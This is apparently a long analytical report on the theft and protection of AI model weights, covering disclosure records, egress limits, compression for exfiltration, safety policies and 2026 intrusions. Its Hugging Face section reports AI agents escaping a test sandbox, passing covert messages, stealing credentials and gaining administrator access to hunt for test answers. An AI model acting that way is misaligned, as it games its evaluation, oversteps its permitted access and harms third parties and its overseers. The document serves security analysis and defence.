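Investigators traced the attacks to computers at two campuses in China, but told Markoff that the origin might be hidden. In a leaked cable, the American embassy in Beijing later blamed the Politburo, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Segal, in *WikiLeaks, Google, and the Politburo*, warned that this claim came from one unidentified source, and that outsiders didn't know whether the source was in a position to know. MITRE's *Elderwood* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, describes a "suspected" Chinese espionage group as "reportedly responsible". The choice of targets may be better evidence of state involvement than the network traces, since a criminal gang would have little use for activists' email.

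A thief can copy source code, like model weights, and leave the original untouched. Weights are usually much larger files, but size alone would not have stopped the Aurora intruders. Moving a 1-terabyte model in two days takes a connection of about 46 megabits per second, which is slower than many home broadband lines.

After the Aurora attack, Google limited the damage by tightening security at its data centres and continuing to change its systems, so the stolen code gradually went out of date. A company that lost a model could also protect its next one, but the stolen copy would keep all its abilities. Google's improvements make Aurora an imperfect guide to how well the company would resist a similar attack today.

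### The public record for AI companies

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They noted that intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by getting into Microsoft's email systems.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the public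 learned of the breach 15 months after the staff did, and only because people inside the company talked to a newspaper.

In 2026, Fireworks AI disclosed that intruders had reached incomplete customer weights. That intrusion came closer to weight theft than either earlier breach, but it doesn't establish that a state has obtained a working frontier model.

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and asked about their defences against such theft. Reuters first reported the letters in an article by Alper, whose French version is titled *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Neither the companies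 nor China's embassy in Washington immediately responded to requests for comment.

Full answers would be valuable because they would show how often attackers try and how far they get before failing. But companies can report only the attempts they have detected, so an answer of "none" would not rule out undetected ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to say as little as possible.

### How much the silence proves

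If states had stolen frontier weights, the public might well not know. RAND reports that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and that few of the top-level state attacks its interviewees knew of had become public. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers lack the classified intelligence on threats that governments have. A government might therefore know about a theft that the developer had missed, and keep quiet to protect its source.

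Aurora shows how selectively companies can disclose breaches. Markoff reported that the attackers had compromised more than two dozen other companies, the vast majority of which had not acknowledged it. At one of them, investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years. Google's statement was unusually open, but it omitted part of the breach, which stayed out of public view for more than three years. The Japan Times (2013) then reported officials' account that the intruders had also reached a database of US surveillance targets, including court orders that could have shown China which of its agents were under investigation.

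How far silence should lower anyone's estimate depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Let *p* be the chance, before considering the public record, that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and let *q* be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the chance that a theft happened is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

The starting chances in the table are invented.

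| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |

If RAND's interviewees are right about the most capable states, the first row is the closest to reality, and the lack of reported thefts is very weak evidence against theft by those states. It is better evidence against theft by criminals, who are more likely to reveal a theft by demanding a ransom, selling the file or posting it online.

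A thief who used the model openly might also reveal the theft. If the thief published the weights, the developer could compare them with its own, much as Di Ferrante compared the leaked LLaMA files with Meta's. If the thief only offered the model as an online service, outsiders could look for the same unusual mistakes and turns of phrase. But training one model on another's answers can produce the same similarities. American agencies have accused six Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Similar answers from a Chinese model and an American one are therefore weak evidence of stolen weights.

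A persistent gap between rivals' models is more informative. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and Chinese companies had become major developers of open-weight models. A company that had received a current frontier model from its government would have little reason to stay months behind. The gap is therefore evidence against theft followed by commercial release, though a company might disguise a stolen model or lack the chips to serve it widely. The gap is almost no evidence about whether an intelligence service has stolen a model for its own use.

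The record also comes largely from years when weights were less worth stealing. A state had little reason to use one of its best operations to steal a model that could barely help its hackers, especially if a better one was due in months. As models become more useful for hacking and weapons research, states have more reason to steal them, so the past rate of theft, which is unknown, is probably lower than the future rate.

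States have had the means to attempt this kind of theft. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. At least one service of that size has probably tried to steal frontier weights by now. It is much harder to judge from outside whether any has succeeded. Still, a company with a dangerous model should expect attempts at the level RAND calls OC4, and possibly OC5, its category for a leading state's top priorities.

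### What a state might do with a stolen model

After a public leak, anyone with enough hardware can use the model. A state that steals a model has reason to keep its copy secret. Publishing it would expose the theft and arm the state's enemies, and the developer might find and close the route the thieves used. State theft therefore usually gives the model to fewer users than a public leak does, but those users have the money, engineers and organisation to put it to work.

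States can also run a stolen model on a large scale. If a trillion-parameter model needs 13 accelerators, as estimated earlier, a state with 10,000 could run more than 700 copies at once, each handling many requests. The Aurora intruders wanted activists' email and records of American surveillance. An intelligence service with similar aims could use a model to translate and sort stolen messages, or to look for flaws in other countries' software.

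Bengio and colleagues note that companies have learned from their own security analyses that some state-linked hackers already use the AI tools they serve. A developer would not have that evidence for a stolen copy of its model. A state attack that relied on the copy might look like any other attack, so even a serious increase in harm could be hard to trace to the theft.

How much a state gains from a stolen model depends on what it already has. A large service with thousands of skilled hackers would get more work done, but it could carry out many of the same operations without the model. A poorer state might gain more. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, according to RAND, so a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would add a lot to its resources.

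A state is also easier to deter than an anonymous group of downloaders. It has territory, trade and embassies, and other governments can threaten to retaliate or offer an agreement. These measures work poorly if those governments can't establish who stole the model, and investigators of the Aurora intrusion never publicly established beyond doubt who was behind it. They also do little to protect people the state governs, such as the activists whose accounts the Aurora intruders wanted.

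If a state steals model weights, the largest danger of misuse may come later, if the state loses its copy. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. One was a tool the agency had kept for its own operations, and the following month attackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

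In the earlier formula, *H* was the harm if everyone had unrestricted access to the model. Suppose that a state which guards its copy causes a tenth of *H*, and that there is a 20% chance it later loses the copy to the public, causing all of *H*. The expected harm is then

$$0.8 \times 0.1H + 0.2 \times H = 0.28H$$

The possibility of a second leak nearly triples the expected harm, from 0.1*H* to 0.28*H*. These numbers are invented too, and a leak delayed by several years would do less damage if defences improved in the meantime. But we can't assume the theft is harmless to everyone else just because the state intends to keep the model secret. The stolen copy would depend on that state's security, which the original developer can neither inspect nor improve.

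### The national-advantage argument

Apart from the risk of misuse, officials often cite competition between countries as a reason to stop state theft. A lead in AI may give the United States economic and military power, and a rival that steals a model can catch up without paying for the research. Khanna made both arguments in his letters, writing that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could wipe out America's lead with a single click.

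The national-advantage argument applies even to models that aren't dangerous. If a rival stole a model that was useful only for writing software, the company could lose billions of dollars' worth of research, and its country could lose an industry. The rival could benefit without removing any of the model's safeguards. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could respond to AI threats, begins its theft scenario with attackers who want "status as a global superpower". That motive fits the national-advantage argument better than it fits ordinary misuse.

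Merging the two arguments makes it harder to tell what has been stolen. In April 2026 a White House memo accused entities, mainly in China, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'* described this as an accusation of stealing AI models. If the concern is America's lead, it may not matter much whether a rival got its abilities from answers or from weights. But distillation does not require a failure of weight security, so the accusation does not add a case to the record of weight theft.

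The two arguments can also support opposite policies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and complains that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese ones. One heading in its recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". If the aim is national influence, publishing the weights of a strong American model makes sense because it could help win customers from Chinese companies. But if the model were dangerous, publishing its weights would make them available to every would-be attacker without any need for theft.

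Preventing misuse and protecting a national lead also call for different levels of security. A company that can stop criminals but not a major intelligence service has prevented many of the thefts most likely to put a model in the hands of terrorists or the public. It has done much less to protect a national lead, because the rival most able to exploit the model can still steal it. Someone concerned only with American advantage wants security in order to stop that rival, and has little reason to care how well a Chinese laboratory guards its own weights, while someone concerned with misuse should want that laboratory to guard them well too.

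## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and limits on outgoing data

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. ASL-3 includes measures to make the served model harder to misuse and measures to protect its weights. Roughly, the security measures are designed to stop criminals, and Anthropic accepts that a determined intelligence service might still get in.

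Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it. The standard is required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and the company could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

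The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic guards the weights because a thief could run the model without these classifiers. It thinks a weapons project would need a model's help many times over a long period, and a stolen copy could provide that help without interruption.

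### Which attackers it covers

Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some of Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or the about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

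Anthropic excludes these groups because it expects testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is more plausible for biology than for hacking, where even a leading state could gain from a stolen model. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, Anthropic's policy still had no threshold for offensive hacking in August 2026. Yet the blogger found that hacking was the biggest reason for changes in that assessment, including those in its appendix on weight security.

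If a state later lost control of its stolen copy, the model could also reach people with basic scientific training, whom ASL-3 is meant to stop.

### The late change on insiders

Anthropic widened the exclusions on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its log of policy changes.

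A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has no such access and can't request it. ASL-3 therefore covers threats from employees whose jobs give them no way to access these systems, but not from employees whose jobs do.

The larger the excluded group, the more this weakens the standard. The footnote doesn't give the group's size, but it could include a large share of the technical staff, since researchers routinely run, test and retrain models. The change also fits badly with the aim of stopping criminal gangs, because taking over an employee's account is a common way to break in. Anthropic still aims to stop a gang from stealing the weights through the account of an employee with access, but doesn't aim to stop the employee from doing the same, and few controls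 can distinguish between them.

RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates, so Anthropic's level 3 promises less than RAND's despite the shared number.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's defences would have met the earlier wording, but the timing raises the question. Its policy required ASL-3 security for any model that might need it, and Opus 4 was about to become the first such model. The defences may well have been good enough. For example, Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old wording but cost too much to keep.

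### Two-person approval and other controls

Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These rules apply to the same people the amended footnote excludes, so Anthropic tries to restrain them but doesn't claim that the restraint is enough.

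Other controls guard against routes an outsider might take. Company laptops block programs that Anthropic has not approved. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and developers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time, but a blind spot in the model could let the same kind of mistake through repeatedly. Anthropic also sets traps for intruders. Its 2024 plans for ASL-3 included using fake model weights as traps, since nobody has an honest reason to open them.

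In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range that its standard anticipated. Partners that host its models must maintain equivalent controls. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which implies that some systems or people did not yet follow them. Such exceptions are normal in a large organisation, but a single one in the wrong place can be enough for an attacker to exploit.

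### Why a cap on outgoing data suits weights

Most of these controls are similar to those a bank would use. The more unusual one is an egress limit, which restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called its version preliminary and did not publish the limit. It expects to lower the limit over time until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to copy a model before someone noticed. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, adds that the work forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

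Limits on outgoing data suit model weights because the weight file is huge and ordinary answers are small. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which is as much data as 67 million such users receive in a day. A stolen password list might be no larger than a few users' chats, so a cap would hardly slow the thief.

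The following example is illustrative. Suppose a thief has already reached the 2-terabyte file and can send out 1 gigabyte a day that the company fails to distinguish from normal traffic. Copying the file takes 2,000 days. If the thief can compress it 16-fold, copying takes 125. Suppose also that the company has a 1% chance each day of discovering the theft, which would stop it. In general, if *M* is the file's size, *c* the compression, *E* the daily outflow and *p* the daily chance of discovery, the thief needs

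$$T = \frac{M}{cE}$$

days, and the chance of finishing undiscovered is

$$(1-p)^T$$

Without compression, that chance is 0.99^2,000, or about 2 in a billion. With 16-fold compression it is 0.99^125, or about 28%.

| Compression | Days at 1 GB a day | Chance of finishing | Days at 100 MB a day | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2 in a billion | 20,000 | Practically zero |
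| 4-fold | 500 | 0.7% | 5,000 | Practically zero |
| 16-fold | 125 | 28% | 1,250 | 3.5 in a million |
| 100-fold | 20 | 82% | 200 | 13% |

The company can offset compression by lowering the cap on unnoticed outflow by the same factor. If thieves learn to make the file 16 times smaller, cutting the cap 16-fold, to about 63 megabytes a day, restores the original odds. Raising the daily chance of discovery from 1% to 3.6% would also reduce the thieves' chance of finishing in 125 days from 28% to 1%.

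Anthropic can set the cap but can only guess at the chance of discovery. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. If the chance of discovery had been 1% each day, the uploads would have had about a 0.3% chance of staying hidden that long. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than Google watched those documents, but 1% a day may still be optimistic. The calculation also uses the same chance for every day, although Brown and colleagues point out that a more active thief might be easier to detect.

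A cap on outgoing data is hardest to use on a popular service. If 100 million people each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes daily, which is more than the whole model. A single limit on the total would not prevent theft of the weights, so the company has to set limits for each server or watch for unusual patterns in the traffic. Pictures and video make this harder. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, half an hour of video contains as much data as the daily text of 37,500 users. They suggest putting the machines that hold the language model's weights behind a low-bandwidth connection and generating images and sound elsewhere, so that only text has to leave those machines.

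Limits on outgoing data are much easier to apply to an unreleased model, because it has no customers and needs to send out little data. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had developed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A company can put its tightest limits on a model like that while only its own staff use it. These limits don't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so physical security still matters.

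### How small a stolen copy could be

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and they usually stop at about 4-fold because the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania, Georgia Tech and the Center for AI Safety, tested how much smaller a file this approach allows. They used two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family and scored the repaired copies on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%.

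| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 70.5% |
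| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The second row is the main result. Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points, and the repair used about 0.01% as much text as the model's original training. When they trained random weights the same way, the score stayed near chance, so the ability must have come from the stolen copy.

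The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression and five at 5-fold. However, it was repaired with only a twentieth as much text, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more repair.

Their summary also gives a figure of 100-fold, which is extrapolated rather than demonstrated. The team compressed Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, as much as 160-fold and found that its parameters stayed close to their original values. They did not have the resources to test fully whether the compressed model still worked. Similar measurements on other models suggest that larger ones may be easier to compress, which would be bad for companies with trillion-parameter models.

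MMLU is also a lenient measure of how useful a stolen copy would be. A thief who wants help with a complex attack needs the model's best abilities, and a copy could lose some of those while still answering most exam questions correctly. RAND advised companies to plan as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. These experiments support that advice and give a cautious company some reason to assume an even smaller file.

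### Watermarks and other defences

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights to protect them. In the first, they trained a model to be harder to compress, but the compressed file grew by only 3–10%, and the increase varied. In the example above, a 10% increase would lengthen the theft from 125 days to about 138 and lower the thief's chance of finishing from 28% to 25%.

In the second defence, the company regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer with little computation. Recovering a whole model at once looked much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down, but a company could not rely on it.

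The third defence, forensic watermarking, was the most successful. The researchers hid a 128-bit message in the weights of one layer, recording the time and where that copy was stored. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one data-centre processor, and they could still read the whole message after fine-tuning. A company that put a different mark on each server's copy could learn which server a stolen copy came from, close that route and perhaps take the thief to court.

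Like the watermark in the Mistral model, the mark cannot stop someone from copying the weights. It helps only if the company obtains the stolen weights, which an intelligence service would probably keep secret. Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark. Still, adding it takes so few resources that a company loses little by doing so.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

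In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original approach as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights. Version 3.0 (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

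| What a model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams to create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
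| Dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious research on security, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

ASL-3 is now the minimum, and Anthropic expects to maintain it whatever its competitors do. SL4, the level meant to stop an intelligence agency's routine operations, appears only in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. If Anthropic built a model in the second row, its own plan would not require it to protect the weights from a state. Anthropic revised the second row's threshold in May 2026. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, a model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but both columns of safeguards are essentially unchanged.

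In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments without lowering its existing protections. The old commitment was also less firm than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same abilities without equivalent ones, and because the company had never clearly defined its next level, ASL-4. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to be honest about such limits than to retain a commitment it would not follow.

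Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument is fairly strong for weight security, because a thief can choose the weakest target. Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 27%. If one company made theft impossible, the chance would fall to 19%, and if all three halved their risk instead, it would fall to 14%. One company acting alone would therefore remove nearly a third of the risk, though less than all three acting together. If that company's model were well ahead of the others, securing it would remove much more.

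Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective at a comparable cost. This promise may rarely apply to weight security, since companies keep the details of their defences secret and Anthropic would need strong evidence that a rival was doing better.

The new policy requires two kinds of publication. The first is a roadmap of goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a redacted version of a plan that Anthropic's full-time staff can read in full. By April 2026, Anthropic had begun two research projects from the roadmap aimed at unusually strong security. The second is a risk report every three to six months. One of these lists weight security among Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse, along with classifiers, monitoring and rewards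 for reporting flaws. In a separate report, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 does not pose a significant risk of causing a catastrophe by acting on its own, and describes its notable controls on the weights. These are Anthropic's arguments about its own defences, and readers cannot check the parts it keeps secret.

### What other companies promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published similar frameworks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) compared the frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy at the time, which has since been replaced, scored highest at 34%. Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

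These scores cover far more than weight security. The closest category, risk treatment, had a median score of 21% and combines protection against theft with safeguards on served models and evidence that both work. Low scores may partly reflect how new the field is. The scores also measure whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a company with excellent security but a short policy document would score badly.

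The wording of the promises is a bigger problem for comparing them. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and they tend to commit to developing safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. Several judge their own risk relative to competitors, so if one company weakens its security, others can cite that as a reason to do the same. Anthropic's rewrite moved it closer to this group, though its commitment to keep ASL-3 sets a more specific minimum than a promise of "appropriate" security would.

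### What the law adds

Two jurisdictions give these frameworks legal weight. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A specific promise to protect weights could therefore become enforceable in California, while a vague one would be hard to break, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is also small compared with the value of a frontier model, at just over 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

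### Who checks

Several outsiders check parts of Anthropic's security. Auditors have certified the company under general standards such as ISO 27001. This shows that it has a recognised process for managing security risks, but not that its weights are safe from a criminal gang. Outside experts reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and, in Anthropic's words, "revealed important suggestions" for improving them. The company also hires people to attack its systems. These tests could be the best evidence of how secure the weights are, but publishing detailed results would help real attackers.

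The policy itself gets less scrutiny. According to Williams and Freund, a third party checks each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, such as publishing reports on time. Under version 3.0, an independent reviewer had to examine a risk report only if it covered a "highly capable" model (a very high bar) and Anthropic judged that it had removed significant parts from the public version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. Staff can also report suspected violations anonymously, and many see the unredacted reports.

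Other companies seem to have fewer internal checks. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks earned no points for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk. Three companies mentioned a related role, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not.

In a later risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors on those platforms had also obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview, though it didn't give them the weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside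 tip, after the access had been open for several weeks, and cut them off within 90 minutes.

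## The break-ins of 2026 at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Fireworks AI

In the second half of 2026, intruders broke into three companies that build or host AI models. None of the intruders is known to have set out to steal weights, though those at Fireworks AI may have reached some. The cases show how far an attacker can get inside such a company and how much of the work of a break-in AI can now do.

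| Company | Who got in | How far they got | How it came to light | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models, during a test | Administrator access to parts of its production systems | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | No sign of theft |
| Anthropic, October | Cathedral, a security start-up using AI agents | Sales, personnel and IT systems | Anthropic's monitoring caught part of it, and Cathedral reported it | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
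| Fireworks AI, early October | A criminal group | Customer accounts, billing data and access keys | Fireworks found misuse of its credentials | Press accounts conflict |
| Fireworks AI, 24 October | Attackers who came through a cloud provider | Development machines and customer data | Fireworks noticed the same day | Press accounts conflict |

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, which could use tools and take many steps without human direction. Their test environment had no direct internet access, but it had a service that supplied software packages. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, used it to leave messages for one another, and eventually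 reached the internet through it.

The agents were trying to cheat, and they guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to their tasks. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset, and the next day agents used a specially built dataset to run their own commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

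Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI worked that out only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring of models'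 written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

Neither company has reported a theft of weights. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently related to the tests. The agents were looking for test answers, so this is weak evidence about whether a private model on the site would have been safe from someone trying to steal it. A large model's size might have helped protect it, since a 1-terabyte model is nearly 1,400 times as large as one 731-megabyte file the agents took.

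OpenAI's own weights may have been at greater risk. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in its research environment and obtained access tokens for a service that stores secrets. OpenAI then moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. These precautions were sensible, but they suggest that the weights had been kept in more places than the few central stores RAND's SL3 allows.

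The attack on Hugging Face also offers a rare look at what a frontier model can do without its external safeguards, which is roughly how a thief would run a stolen copy. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its customer filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. A stolen copy would have neither protection, though the 100-fold figure measures how often the models strayed on their own initiative, not how often they would obey a criminal.

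### Cathedral's twelve hours at Anthropic

Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, broke into Anthropic under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and got in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a Washington Post report.

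Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off the access the same day. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

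Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both companies have commercial interests at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, so an alarming report helps to advertise its services. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought them serious. He said that Anthropic could have done much better, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

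If Anthropic's account is right, its weights stayed safe even though its office systems were breached. But the press accounts don't describe any attempt on the weights, and a tester who keeps access to a minimum has to stop sooner than a spy would. Cathedral's route did not lead straight to the weights, but the case leaves open whether the barrier between the office systems and the weights would have held against someone with months to work on it.

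The stolen information could help with a second attempt. Slack messages may reveal who works with the weights and what frustrates them, and salaries and job offers would help an intelligence service decide whom to bribe. The Aurora intruders seem to have used this kind of knowledge against Google. Even a company that separates its weights from its office network has to assume that anyone who breaks into that network will learn a good deal about the people who work with the weights.

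### What the intruders took from Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October it discovered someone misusing its internal credentials. Palo Alto Networks investigators attributed this first break-in to a well-known criminal group that had stolen billing information and customers' access keys, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that access to reach the machines, where they ran their own program and obtained more customer data.

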